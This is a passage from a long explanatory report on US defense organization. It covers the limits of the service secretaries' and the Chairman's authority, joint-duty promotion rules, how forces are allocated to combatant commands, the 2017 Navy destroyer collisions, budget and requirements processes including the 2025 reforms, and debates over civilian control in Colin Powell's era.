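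The Secretary of Defense must keep the service secretaries informed about operations that directly affect their responsibilities. The Army's chief must likewise keep the Secretary of the Army informed about significant operations. If a deployment lasts longer than planned, for example, the Navy may have to delay repairs and replace tired crews. These duties help a service secretary plan for the effects of an operation, but they do not give the secretary a right to object to it.

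The Secretary of Defense can also change who administers and supports the forces assigned to a combatant command. Section 165 gives each service secretary this responsibility for the forces that the department has assigned. After consulting the service secretaries, the Secretary of Defense can give any part of it to a defense agency or a combatant command. The services' role as providers is therefore less secure than it appears from the list of twelve functions.

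The Act did restrict the Secretary in one important way, by removing the 1958 procedure that had let him move or abolish statutory functions unless Congress blocked the change. He can no longer substantially transfer or abolish a function that a statute gives to a particular office, apart from limited exceptions such as those for wartime. Some power therefore left the executive branch, since a major change to the services' legal functions now normally needs a new law. Congress probably removed the procedure because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1983 that a single house of Congress cannot veto an executive decision. Without that veto, the procedure would have left the Secretary much freer than Congress had intended.

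Congress put a weaker restriction on the President in December 2025. Under the current text of the U.S. Code's *Commanders of combatant commands*, a President who removes or transfers a combatant commander early must notify Congress within five days and give the reason. The notice comes after the removal takes effect, so Congress cannot use it to keep the commander in office.

### Joint duty as a condition of promotion

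The Act also tried to change what officers had to do to advance. A colonel on a joint staff who argued against his own service's plans might later face a promotion board from that service, so officers had good reason to defend their service's interests or avoid joint work altogether.

The 1986 Act required officers to serve in a joint duty assignment before promotion to brigadier general or its Navy equivalent, rear admiral (lower half). The assignment had to provide significant experience with forces from different services working together. Jobs within an officer's own department and time at a joint school did not count. The Secretary of Defense could grant exceptions for individual officers, including doctors, chaplains and some scientific specialists. The Secretary could also waive the rule "for the good of the service", but the officer's first job as a general or admiral then had to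 be a joint one.

Congress gave officers who took joint jobs some protection in promotions. Boards considering them had to include an officer chosen by the Chairman who was serving in a joint post. The Chairman then reviewed the results, and the Secretary of Defense had to resolve any dispute between the Chairman and the service secretary before the list went to the President. The Secretary of Defense also had to ensure that officers on the Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman, could expect to be promoted at a rate at least as high as that of officers at their own service's headquarters.

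The highest posts required joint experience as well. To become a combatant commander, an officer needed a formal qualification called the joint specialty and had to have served in a joint assignment as a general or admiral. To become Army Chief of Staff, an officer had to have served in a joint assignment as a general. The President could waive these requirements in the national interest.

Congress has since raised the qualification for promotion to one-star rank and relaxed other parts of the system. The U.S. Code's *Eligibility for consideration for promotion* now requires candidates for that rank to be designated joint qualified officers. Under the Code's *Management policies for joint qualified officers*, that normally means completing joint military education and either a full joint tour or equivalent experience. The Code's *Length of joint duty assignments* sets the minimum tour at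 two years.

| Subject | 1986 Act | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion to first star | Service in a joint duty assignment | Designation as a joint qualified officer |
| Minimum joint tour | Three years for generals and admirals, three and a half for others | Two years |
| Critical posts reserved for joint specialists | At least 1,000 | An "appropriate number" |
| Expected promotion rate for joint specialists | At least that of officers at their service's headquarters | At least that of all comparable officers in their service |

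The current promotion target is probably easier to meet, since a service is likely to send many of its most promising officers to its headquarters. Congress also made exceptions for some careers. Until 1997, the Navy could promote nuclear propulsion specialists to their first star without a full joint tour, but they needed one before their next promotion. Katherine Kuzminski of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Task & Purpose that a more recent policy on joint warfighting experience was "an evolution" of existing law and policy.

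The joint-duty rule probably weakened service loyalty by making work outside the service useful to an ambitious officer. It also made disagreeing with the service less risky for an officer in a joint job. But promotion rates cannot show whether an officer put the wider military's interests first. Some officers may treat the joint tour as a formality, and most still spend the bulk of their careers in the service that trained them.

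The rule's clearest effect was to give the Secretary of Defense more influence over careers that the services had largely controlled. The Secretary sets the standards for joint qualification, designates the officers who meet them and can waive the rule for individuals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*, an analysis of the annual defense bill, reports from promotion boards that considered joint officers still go to the Chairman, and the service secretary's recommendation goes through the Secretary of Defense to the President.

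Congress has recently asked for more information about how the President and the Secretary use this power. Under the defense law for fiscal year 2026, Congress must receive notice when either of them removes an officer's name from a board's report for any reason other than misconduct. A Senate committee's bill for 2027 would let the Secretary temporarily withhold promotion nominations, but the Secretary would have to notify Congress in writing if a delay exceeded 30 days.

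## How forces move from the services to the combatant commands

Since 2005, the Secretary of Defense has used a process called Global Force Management to decide which forces go to which combatant command, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCO 3120.12A*, an order on how the Marines take part. For example, the Secretary would use it to lend a destroyer based in Hawaii to Central Command. The detailed rules are in a classified document, according to the U.S. Space Force's *SPFGM2025-10-02* (2025). Outsiders therefore know the steps of the process much better than the priorities behind any one decision.

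### Assignment, allocation and apportionment

The Secretary distributes forces in three ways, and only two of them give a commander any forces to use.

| Decision | Effect | Duration | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Places a unit under a combatant commander | Until the Secretary changes it | The destroyer belongs to Pacific Command |
| Allocation | Lends a unit to a commander who needs it | A fixed period | The destroyer spends six months with Central Command |
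| Apportionment | Tells planners how many units of a type they may assume they will have | Until the next update | Pacific Command writes a war plan that uses a certain number of destroyers |

Pacific Command has large assigned forces. Central Command has few, so it gets most of the forces it uses through allocation. Apportionment is for planning and does not transfer any forces, so two commanders may write war plans that count on the same division. If both wars broke out at once, the Secretary of Defense would have to decide which commander got it.

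*Advantages of Assigned Forces* (Reed, 2016) argued that the department should assign more forces to the combatant commands on a standing basis. A commander with assigned forces can train with them for years and use them without requesting them each time. But other commanders who need those forces must persuade the Secretary to take them from a colleague who has come to rely on them.

The Space Force's 2025 guidance also lists "directed readiness" among the Secretary's processes. The Secretary uses it to tell the services which forces to keep ready, and so influences the providers' work before any commander has asked for a unit.

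### One request from start to finish

Combatant commanders send most of their requests for forces to Washington once a year, for the next year's allocation plan, but a commander with an urgent need can send a separate request at any time. Suppose the head of Central Command expects attacks on tankers and has no destroyer to spare. His staff describes the mission, the dates and the capability he needs, such as defending merchant ships against missiles, and explains what could happen if no ship comes. He is supposed to ask for a capability and let others choose the ship.

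The Joint Staff checks whether the commander requesting forces has authority for the mission and whether forces he already has could do the job. If the request passes, the Joint Staff sends it to the force providers. A request for a destroyer goes to the Navy's fleet headquarters, which look for a ship with a trained crew and no major repairs due.

The Navy replies with a proposed ship and a statement of risk. It might report that the Hawaii destroyer can go, but that the ship will miss its scheduled time in the shipyard and need more repairs when it returns. Since the ship is assigned to Pacific Command, the head of that command also explains how losing it would affect his plans. A combatant commander can therefore be a force provider too, with the same reasons to object as a service.

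If the two sides disagree, generals and admirals from the Joint Staff, the services and the commands try to settle the dispute, and the hardest cases go to the Joint Chiefs. The Chairman then advises the Secretary, who decides whether to sign the order. If the Secretary signs, the Navy sends the ship, and the head of Central Command takes operational control when it arrives.

The Secretary has to compare two different kinds of risk. Central Command can point to a specific threat in a specific month. The Navy's risk is a gradual loss of maintenance and training, which may not show for years and which no single deployment causes. The Secretary can therefore wear out the fleet by approving a series of requests that are each reasonable.

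Critics have made a similar complaint about the Secretary's priorities. According to War on the Rocks, defense leaders cannot provide forces for everything and lack the strategic direction to choose consistently, so they hedge by spreading forces thinly across the world. The article calls this "peanut-butter spreading".

### Joint Forces Command and its closure

Until 2011, most of these requests reached the services through a combatant command, Joint Forces Command, based in Virginia. The department had created it in 1999 by renaming Atlantic Command and giving it the job of getting the services to work together. It was also the main provider of conventional forces. According to the Atlantic Council, the Secretary had assigned it more than 80 percent of those based in the continental United States. The Joint Staff approved a request and sent it to Joint Forces Command, which found the units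 and managed their deployment.

Secretary Robert Gates proposed closing Joint Forces Command in August 2010 as part of a drive to cut overhead. He said it cost about $240 million a year to operate, with some 2,800 military and civilian posts and about 3,000 contractors. He also thought the services had learned to work together well enough that they no longer needed a four-star headquarters to promote cooperation. An Atlantic Council article objected that the debate had neglected the command's role as a force provider, the role many operational commanders valued most.

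President Barack Obama approved the closure of US Joint Forces Command in a January 6, 2011, memorandum, reprinted in the Federal Register as *Disestablishment of United States Joint Forces Command* (2011). The command held its closing ceremony on August 4, according to Small Wars Journal's *US Joint Forces Command Formally Disestablished* (2011), and formally ceased to exist on August 31, according to the journal's *DOD Releases Unified Command Plan 2011 Change 1*. Under the official closure memorandum, its forces returned to their military departments that month, and the service secretaries became responsible for providing forces whenever the Secretary of Defense directed.

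The closure gave the services back direct control of most forces at home. The Joint Staff took over coordinating requests, so the Chairman's officers gained influence too. The Secretary of Defense made the final decision both before and after 2011. The main effect of the change was to remove a four-star commander who could have spoken for all the providers, which left each service to argue its own case.

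### Whether a provider can refuse

A service cannot lawfully refuse the Secretary's order, but its leaders can report that a unit is not ready, offer a substitute, ask for a later date or formally ask the Secretary to reconsider. A service chief can also raise the matter with the Chairman or Congress.

The services still have some influence in practice because they know the condition of their own forces. The Secretary can order a ship to sail but depends on the Navy to report which ships are ready. A service that describes every option as risky may get its way without refusing an order. Combatant commanders can also exaggerate, since they describe the threat.

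The carrier *Gerald R. Ford* left Virginia in June 2025 for a deployment that sailors would normally expect to last about seven months. In October, Secretary Hegseth sent it from the Mediterranean to the Caribbean, which moved it from European to Southern Command. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Chief of Naval Operations, said publicly in January 2026 that he would push back if asked to extend the deployment again, citing the strain on the crew and the repairs waiting at home. His objection may have affected the discussion, but in February the administration ordered the carrier to the Middle East anyway, as forces gathered before the war with Iran.

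Forces for the Middle East also came from the Pacific. The carrier *Abraham Lincoln* left the South China Sea for the region in January 2026. A year earlier, the department had moved a Patriot air defense battalion from Pacific Command to Central Command. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads Pacific Command, told senators that the move took 73 flights by large cargo planes. In these cases one force employer lost forces to another, and both had to accept the result. Under this process, only the Secretary's judgment protects a region from losing forces to a crisis elsewhere.

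### Demand, supply and readiness

Combatant commanders ask for far more ships than the Navy has. Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then Chief of Naval Operations, told Congress in 2014 that meeting every request would take about 450 ships, when the Navy had fewer than 300. In February 2017 the Navy's second-ranking officer, Admiral William Moran, said it could meet only about 40 percent of the demand from regional commanders.

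These figures probably overstate the shortage. The Navy pays for the ships a combatant commander requests, so he has little reason to ask for fewer than he would like. The Navy also has an interest in publicizing unmet requests when it wants a larger fleet. But the figures do show that the Secretary turns down or reduces many of the combatant commanders' requests.

Evidence of strain on the ships is stronger because it does not depend on what commanders asked for. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported problems for years. In Senate testimony, GAO (2017) reported that the fleet had shrunk by about 18 percent since 1998 while the number of ships deployed overseas stayed near 100. Each ship therefore had to spend more of its time deployed.

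Between fiscal years 2011 and 2016, repairs ran late on 107 of 169 surface ships, and the Navy lost 6,603 days when those ships could have been operating. Late repairs leave fewer ships available, so the Navy has to keep others at sea longer, and those ships then need more repairs. The division between providers and employers explains only part of this cycle, because the Navy chose how many sailors to put on each ship and shipyards had their own problems.

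In December 2024, the Government Accountability Office reported that half of the Navy's amphibious ships, which carry Marines, were in poor condition and that some had missed years of operations and training.

### The collisions of 2017

On June 17, 2017, the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with the container ship *ACX Crystal* off Japan, and seven sailors died. On August 21 the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore, killing ten more. The collisions were the third and fourth serious accidents involving Navy ships in the western Pacific that year. Repairs to the two destroyers would probably cost more than $500 million, according to the Hudson Institute's *What We Learned from the Navy's Collision Inquiries*.

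Both ships were based at Yokosuka, Japan. Destroyers based in the United States normally go through repairs and training, pass a series of tests and then deploy. The Navy expected its ships in Japan to be available for operations nearly all the time, so their crews had to fit training into gaps in the schedule.

The gaps were too small for crews to keep all their certifications current. GAO found that 37 percent of the warfare certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired as of June 2017, more than five times the share two years earlier. A certification is the Navy's formal finding that a crew can perform a task, and some of the expired ones covered basic seamanship. Officers could let a ship sail without a current certification if they wrote a plan to reduce the risk, and by 2017 such plans had become routine.

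The Navy carried out two broad inquiries. Admiral Philip Davidson, the head of Fleet Forces Command, led the Comprehensive Review, released in November. The Navy ordered it because the collisions and similar incidents pointed to problems beyond the two crews, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Releases Results of the Comprehensive Review of Surface Force Incidents* (2017). Navy Secretary Richard Spencer commissioned the Strategic Readiness Review, which followed in December and looked more at the department's leaders.

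Spencer's reviewers directly blamed operational demand. According to Defense News' *New SECNAV report criticizes Navy culture and top brass decisions* (2017), they described a Navy that could not say no to combatant commanders despite its smaller fleet and tight budgets. They said the Navy had carried a "must do" culture from wartime into peacetime and given up long-term readiness to complete the next mission. One of their four main recommendations, in the U.S. Navy's summary, was to match supply and demand. The Navy could adjust only the supply itself, since the Secretary of Defense decides how much of the demand to meet.

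The report deserves some caution because it came from the Navy Secretary's own office and blames other people's requests. Bryan Clark, a former Navy officer at a Washington think tank, praised Spencer for being clear about excessive deployments. But Clark (2017), in *Reviewing the Navy's Strategic Readiness Review*, also found that the report had too little hard data. The Hoover Institution blamed Washington more broadly for cutting investment in ships, maintenance and training while demand stayed high.

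Global Force Management gave little protection here. Both destroyers were already assigned to Pacific Command, so their ordinary patrols did not need a new request, a statement of risk from the Navy or a decision by the Secretary. This is a weakness in Reed's case for standing assignment, which keeps forces available but also removes an occasion to check whether they are ready.

The division between provider and employer was also weaker in Japan than on paper. Navy officers in the Seventh Fleet, which runs naval operations in the western Pacific, scheduled the ships' missions and also had to find time for the ships' training. When the two conflicted, the mission usually took priority, and no separate provider nearby could object. The Navy responded by separating the jobs again. It set up an independent group in Yokosuka to oversee training and standards on behalf of the head of the Pacific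 Fleet, according to the U.S. 7th Fleet, and restored a more careful process for scheduling ships.

That group still reported to the head of the Pacific Fleet, who both prepares ships for the Navy and commands them for Pacific Command. The group had no power to keep an untrained crew in port, though it could make the crew's lack of training harder to overlook.

### Causes that had nothing to do with the division

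The immediate causes were mistakes in seamanship. The *Fitzgerald*'s officers did not give way to a ship approaching from their right, as the rules of navigation required. They did not sound a warning or call the captain, who was asleep. The sailors watching the radar did not give the bridge a clear picture of the traffic.

On the *John S. McCain*, the captain saw that the sailor at the wheel was struggling to manage both course and speed, and ordered another sailor to take over the speed. During the change, the crew moved the steering to the second sailor's station without realizing it, and thought they had lost steering. When they tried to slow down, they slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, which turned the ship into the tanker's path. Federal accident investigators later criticized the design of the touch-screen controls and the Navy's training and supervision. Some of the sailors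 on watch had come from another ship with different controls.

A tired, undertrained crew is more likely to make such mistakes, so operational demand probably contributed. But the Navy, as the force provider, had created many of the conditions itself through decisions about people and training that no combatant commander had asked for. In 2003 it replaced months of classroom instruction for new surface officers with computer lessons completed aboard ship. It also cut crews to save money. GAO cited a 2014 Navy study that found sailors were on duty 108 hours a week, against a standard of about 80.

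The Navy had received plenty of warning. At a hearing on September 19, 2017, Senator John McCain, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked why the Navy had not effectively carried out recommendations from GAO and a 2010 panel on the surface fleet.

By then the Navy had relieved or was about to relieve the commanders of the destroyer squadron, the strike group and the Seventh Fleet. The head of the Pacific Fleet later lost his chance of promotion and retired. These officers had let the ships sail unprepared, so the discipline was reasonable. The Navy could not discipline the officials outside it who set the demand, because it has no power over the head of a combatant command or the Secretary of Defense.

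Congress could limit both sides. Wicker told a later hearing on readiness that he and McCain had introduced a bill in February 2018 in response to the two reviews (U.S. Senate, 2018). The defense law for fiscal year 2019 then barred the Navy from basing a ship overseas for more than ten years at a time. A service chief who wants to bring such a ship home can now cite a statute, which the Secretary of Defense cannot set aside merely because a combatant commander wants to keep the ship.

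## Who controls the money and the choice of weapons

Combatant commanders can use only what the services have already bought. A destroyer's radar, missiles and crew size result from budget decisions the Navy proposed years before a commander asked for the ship.

### How a weapon gets its money

The Defense Department builds its budget through a yearly process that Secretary Robert McNamara began in 1961. Each cycle typically starts more than two years before the department spends the money, according to the Congressional Research Service. Suppose the Navy wants a radar that can track small drones and hopes to start buying it in fiscal year 2029, which begins in October 2028.

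In 2026 the Secretary's policy staff starts work on the Defense Planning Guidance, which sets out where each part of the department should invest and cut. The Chairman, the military departments and the combatant commanders contribute to it. Guidance that favors drone defense helps the Navy argue for the radar, but it normally doesn't specify which equipment to buy.

The Navy makes that choice when it drafts its five-year spending plan and weighs the radar against submarines, aircraft and ship repairs. The plan must also describe the risk of underfunding programs. The Secretary's own analysts, in the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, review every department's plan, and the Secretary may order changes.

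Navy officials then turn the first year of the plan into a detailed budget, which the department's comptroller checks. The department sends its request to the White House budget office in December 2027, and the President sends it to Congress the following February. The armed services committees write a bill that authorizes programs, and the appropriations committees write one that funds them. Either bill can add or drop the radar. Once the Navy has the money, it can sign a contract, but installing the radar across the fleet may take many more years.

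Much of the services' power comes from writing the first draft. The Secretary can overrule any item, but his analysts have time to challenge only some of the thousands of programs. *Unification of the United States Armed Forces* (Lovelace, 1996), a study for the Army War College, found that the planning guidance had increased the Secretary's authority over programs and budgets, but that the services still dominated decisions about what the military needed.

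### What the commands spend themselves

The Department of Defense requested $849.8 billion for fiscal year 2025, according to its *FY2026 Budget Request*. The Army's share was $185.8 billion, the Navy's $257.6 billion and the Air Force's $262.1 billion. Together the three military departments accounted for 83 percent of the request, and the rest was for defense-wide agencies and programs.

The commands' own funds are tiny by comparison, and most sit inside service accounts. The Department of War's *Operation and Maintenance Programs (O-1)* (2026) lists these amounts in the Army and Navy accounts:

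| Budget line, in millions of dollars | 2025 actual | 2026 total | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa Command (Army) | 424 | 433 | 694 |
| European Command (Army) | 361 | 403 | 511 |
| Southern Command (Army) | 273 | 226 | 465 |
| US Forces Korea (Army) | 71 | 77 | 78 |
| Combatant commanders' operations and missions (Navy) | 529 | 1,008 | 2,100 |
| Total | 1,657 | 2,146 | 3,847 |

The 2025 total is about 0.2 percent of the whole department's request for that year. It leaves out the headquarters that the Air Force pays for, and Special Operations and Cyber Commands, which have their own budgets. Even so, the other commands' funds would have to be about five times the amount in the table to reach 1 percent. An exact share is hard to calculate because, as GAO found in 2013, the services' budget documents do not clearly show what each command receives.

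The 2027 request would more than double these budget lines from their 2025 level. The commands' share would still be only about a quarter of 1 percent of the department's total request, which is $1.5 trillion according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’27 Budget Requests Compare*.

A commander can run an expensive campaign without controlling much of the money behind it, because the services pay most of the bills for forces in the field. For example, when the Department of Defense (2025) needed more money for operations in Central Command's region, including the defense of Red Sea shipping, it put about $1.03 billion of that money in the Army's operating account.

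The law also steers the commands away from buying weapons. Under *10 USC 166*, the department's budget includes a separate proposal for the commands' activities, such as joint exercises, training, contingencies and selected operations. The Secretary decides which activities to include, after consulting the Chairman.

### How commanders make their needs known

Each combatant commander sends the department an integrated priority list, which ranks the shortages that most affect the command's missions. For example, Central Command might rank defense against drones first. The services are supposed to consider these lists when they draft their spending plans, but they do not have to fund every item. Lovelace wanted commanders to list the capabilities they needed instead of particular programs, and wanted the lists to become the main basis for military requirements.

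The Chairman can argue for a commander's request. The 1986 Act required the Chairman to assess how well the services' programs match the combatant commands' priorities and to suggest alternatives within the expected budget. If the Navy left out the radar, the Chairman could recommend adding it and cutting something else, but the Secretary could ignore the recommendation.

A third route ran through the Joint Requirements Oversight Council. The Vice Chairman leads it, and its other members are senior officers from the services. From 2003 until 2025 the council oversaw a process called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System. A service or command described a gap in what US forces could do, and analysts studied ways to fill it. The council then decided whether to approve the requirement, though approval did not guarantee money.

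The council was a weak check on the services because its members came from them, and each had reason to avoid challenging the others' proposals. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office reported that the services had sponsored almost 70 percent of the proposals it reviewed, with little involvement from the combatant commands. Virtually every proposal since 2003 had been approved, after an average wait of up to ten months.

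Commanders whose funding requests the department rejects can still appeal to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Defense Budget Matters* requires an annual report on service and combatant command priorities that the President's budget does not fund. The requests can be small. In 2025, Northern Command asked for $6.5 million for an artificial intelligence platform and $5 million to test whether AI could help with harder work such as drafting plans, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

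Many of these disputes come from a difference in time horizon. A combatant commander usually holds the post for about three years and may have to fight during that time, so he has good reason to want equipment now, even if it would be useless in another region or a later war. A service chief has to think about a fleet or an army that will still be in use decades later, and may see a device made for the present war as a threat to a more important program.

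### Mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq

By 2004, roadside bombs were killing and maiming US troops in Iraq, and the military's standard vehicle, the Humvee, protected them poorly against explosions from below. Mine-resistant vehicles sit higher and have V-shaped hulls that push the blast outward. In February 2005, Marine commanders in western Iraq sent an urgent request for 1,169 of them.

The request went to the Marine Corps' combat development office in Virginia. The Defense Department's inspector general later found that officials there stopped work on it in August 2005, after Marine leaders decided to rely on Humvees with more armor. The decision had some logic, because factories were already making armored Humvees in quantity, while mine-resistant vehicles were heavy and awkward for a service that travels by ship. The Army and Marines also hoped to replace the Humvee with a new light vehicle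 of their own design.

Commanders in Iraq asked again in 2006, this time through the joint process for urgent needs. They requested 185 vehicles in May and 1,000 more in July. By early 2007 the services had agreed to buy several thousand, but few had arrived.

Robert Gates, who had become Secretary of Defense in December 2006, broke the deadlock. In April 2007 he read in USA Today that no Marines had died in these vehicles in more than 300 attacks. On May 2 he made the vehicles the department's highest purchasing priority. He set up a task force to speed production, and in June the program received first claim on scarce materials such as armor steel. By his later account, the department bought about 27,000 of the vehicles for nearly $40 billion.

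In March 2007, before Gates acted, the Senate voted 98 to 0 to add $1.5 billion for the vehicles. Most of the money came from emergency war funding, so the services did not have to give up their own programs to pay for them. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a Secretary could force such a purchase through the regular budget.

The case also does not fit neatly into a story of commanders against services, because the first request came from Marines and stalled within the Marine Corps. The officers in Iraq wanted protection that year, while those in Virginia had to think about the whole service and its future. Neither the combatant commander's authority over operations nor the joint council settled the matter quickly. Gates's order came more than two years after the first request, and only after a newspaper report got his attention.

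The services' doubts about the vehicles had some basis. In late 2007 the Marine Corps cut its planned order from about 3,700 to 2,300, partly because the vehicles were too heavy for some roads and bridges. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan argued in 2012 that the vehicles had saved no more lives than cheaper ones with moderate armor, but Gates and others believed they had saved many. After the wars, the department scrapped or gave away thousands of them. However many lives the vehicles saved, commanders waited too long for a serious answer to an urgent request.

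### The changes of 2025 and 2026

On August 20, 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered an end to the joint requirements process. The order let the services set requirements again after 22 years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. A service official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* (2025) welcomed the speed but wondered whether the services would be moving "in the right direction".

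The replacement gives the services more freedom over requirements but less control over money. The Department of War's memorandum *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (November 7, 2025) directs the council to stop approving the services' own requirements, as far as the law allows, and instead to rank the military's most important operational problems each year. A new office works with companies and the services to test possible solutions.

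A new board, led jointly by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman, then recommends which solutions to fund. Starting with the fiscal 2027 budget cycle, the Secretary's analysts set aside part of the department's expected budget in a reserve, and the board's decisions determine where that money goes. A service that offers a good solution to a highly ranked problem can win some of it back. In exceptional cases, the board can also single out a service's program for change or termination.

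Who gains most from the change depends on the size of the reserve, which the memorandum does not set. If the reserve stays small, the services will have gained, since they now approve most of their own requirements. A large reserve would give the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman strong control over what the services build. Combatant commanders gain less either way. The Joint Staff still collects and ranks their needs, but neither leader of the board is a combatant commander.

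The new board would have helped with mine-resistant vehicles only if someone had ranked roadside bombs as a major problem and money had been available. Feinberg also ordered a review of the separate process for urgent needs, a process that matters more than the board to a commander already at war.

The department is also changing how it buys weapons, under what it calls the Warfighting Acquisition System. McGrady (2026), in *Why the last tactical mile is crucial to acquisition reform*, supports the effort but argues that it will succeed only if it reaches the people who use the equipment in combat. McGrady heads CNA, a research organization that does much of its work for the Navy.

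The American Enterprise Institute's *Durable Defense* (2026), by the defense analyst Mackenzie Eaglen, warns that the reforms will not produce lasting results without sustained support and structural changes. The risk is clear for the requirements process, which was changed by memorandum. A later Secretary could reverse that change with another memorandum, whereas a law would be harder to undo.

Congress has so far left the budget cycle itself in place, although a commission it created recommended in March 2024 that the department replace the cycle with a simpler system that links money more closely to strategy. Feinberg's memorandum instead fits the new reserve into the existing cycle.

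### How far the budget limits a commander

Budget control gives the services far more influence over future operations than over current ones. If the Navy buys few minesweepers for twenty years, the Secretary cannot give Central Command a large minesweeping force next month. But the Navy cannot use its budget to stop a particular operation it dislikes. The ships already exist, the Secretary can order them to sail, and the department can move money to cover the cost, within limits that Congress sets.

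The services control even future forces only as long as the Secretary lets their proposals stand. They have the most influence when he is busy or has no strong view, as in the first two years of the dispute over mine-resistant vehicles. Within the executive branch, then, the budget delays the Secretary's decisions more than it limits them.

Congress is the only participant the Secretary cannot overrule. For fiscal year 2027, the department proposed reducing or ending funding for several aircraft, including the Air Force's E-7A radar plane and the Army's Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters. The House proposed authorizing $1.7 billion more than the department requested for selected weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Members of Congress may add money to protect jobs at home as well as to meet a military need, so their changes do not always help the commanders.

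Congress can also give some of this power away. In 2025 it passed Public Law 119-21, a large budget law outside the yearly appropriations bills, and the department drew up a plan for spending the defense money in it. That law provided $633 million of the $898 million for 2026 in the Navy's account for combatant commanders' direct missions. The plan did not match the assumptions in the department's regular budget request. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the department reported $26.6 billion in resulting shortfalls. The committee also received the unfunded priority lists from the service chiefs and combatant commanders.

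Lovelace argued that unifying the armed forces tends to weaken Congress's control over them, and that Congress has therefore avoided centralizing too much authority in the executive branch. Separate service budgets help Congress keep some of that control by letting its committees fund one service's program over the Secretary's objection and by giving each service chief a reason to tell Congress what the Secretary's budget leaves out.

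## The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs as adviser without command

Separate services give Congress more than one account of what the military needs. Before 1986, the President and the Secretary of Defense usually got only one, because the Joint Chiefs settled their differences before giving advice. Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act, the Chairman gives his own advice instead of the chiefs' agreed view. Congress gave the Chairman a large staff and a deputy to help with this, but did not give him command of any forces.

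### From a committee's advice to one officer's

James Locher, who had run the Senate study behind the Act, described the old process in *Has It Worked?* (2001). A Joint Staff paper went through five levels of review, and each service could in effect block it at every level. The chiefs then had to agree unanimously on whatever was left. James Schlesinger, Secretary of Defense from 1973 to 1975, called the resulting advice "generally irrelevant, normally unread, and almost always disregarded". Secretaries turned to their civilian staff for advice instead.

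The Chairman was in no position to offer better advice. General David Jones complained in 1982, in an article later reprinted in the military journal JFQ, that only five people worked directly for him. The Joint Staff served the chiefs as a group. The Chairman also had no permanent deputy, so other chiefs stood in when he was away. *All Rise for Chairman Powell* (Campbell, 1991) reports that seven different officers acted as Chairman during a crucial period before the Iran hostage raid, and that each needed a briefing before he could decide anything.

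Since 1986 the Chairman has been free to give advice without anyone's agreement, though he must pass on the other chiefs' dissents. Under the U.S. Code, he selects the Joint Staff's officers, in roughly equal numbers from the military departments, and has "authority, direction, and control" over their work. Congress also created the office of Vice Chairman, whose holder normally comes from a different service and outranks every officer except the Chairman. It transferred the chiefs' collective duties to the Chairman and gave him ten new duties concerning resources.

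The Chairman outranks everyone else in uniform, but he can only advise on operational orders and pass them on. General Colin Powell, Chairman from 1989 to 1993, told JFQ that a Chairman "commands nothing" and has only as much influence as the Secretary gives him.

Even close observers have found this arrangement confusing. The Act did not create a direct line of command from field commanders to the Chairman, though Kurt Campbell wrote during the Gulf War that it had. In *Unintended Consequences of the Goldwater-Nichols Act* (1998), Christopher Bourne, a Marine major, argued that a Chairman gains some informal command authority by turning political decisions into military orders and issuing them. This is plausible, because a commander who receives such an order may not know which details the Secretary chose and which came from the Joint Staff.

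### The case against Powell

Powell was the first Chairman to serve his whole tour under the Act. He had been President Reagan's national security adviser, so he knew the White House as well as the Pentagon. In March 1991 Campbell judged that Powell, rather than the Secretary of State or Defense, had been President Bush's most important strategist in the Gulf War.

The historian Richard Kohn warned in *Out of control* (1994) that the military was more alienated from its civilian leaders than at any earlier time in American history. He set out the argument more fully in *The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States* (2002). Kohn measured civilian control by how much influence officers and civilians each had over policy and the use of force, whoever signed the orders. He did not expect a coup, but by his measure officers can weaken civilian control without disobeying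 anyone. They can leave out options, predict terrible consequences, leak to the press or ask friends in Congress for help. Kohn thought the Joint Staff had become the most powerful organization in the department because its speed and expertise often let it frame the choices.

Much of Kohn's evidence came from Powell's tenure, starting with the Base Force plan. As the Cold War ended, Powell proposed cutting the military by about 25 percent while keeping it able to fight two regional wars at nearly the same time. Kohn writes that Powell sold the plan to a skeptical Secretary of Defense and a divided Congress.

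That is evidence of influence, but hardly of defiance. Secretary Dick Cheney could have rejected the plan, and the Act required the Chairman to prepare strategy within realistic budgets. Still, Powell called the Base Force the minimum the country should keep, so civilians debated the cuts from a starting point that a general had chosen. President Bill Clinton's first Secretary of Defense, Les Aspin, later tried to relax the two-war standard. According to Kohn, he gave up when critics charged that the change would embolden America's adversaries.

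Powell's public arguments about Bosnia are harder to defend. In September 1992, while the Bush administration was considering whether to intervene in the war there, he told the New York Times that he opposed using limited force. He followed this with an article in the same newspaper in October and a longer one in Foreign Affairs that winter. The historian Russell Weigley argued in 1993 that Powell had taken decisions away from the President and other civilians, both on Bosnia and on how long to fight the Gulf War. He repeated the charge in *The Soldier, the Statesman, and the Military Historian* (Weigley, 1999).

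Powell replied to Kohn in The National Interest's *An Exchange on Civil-Military Relations* that his civilian leaders had always known beforehand what he was going to do, that Cheney had shown he could fire generals, and that Aspin had rejected some of his recommendations. If his leaders did know beforehand, Powell did not defy President George H. W. Bush over Bosnia. But Clinton had called for stronger action there during the 1992 campaign, so the country's highest-ranking officer was publicly opposing a candidate's policy weeks before the election.

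The sharpest conflict came in 1993, over Clinton's promise to let gay people serve openly. In Kohn's account, the Joint Chiefs floated rumors of mass resignations, encouraged retired officers to stir up opposition, and more or less openly negotiated a compromise with their commander in chief. The compromise, known as "don't ask, don't tell", let gay people serve only if they kept their sexuality secret.

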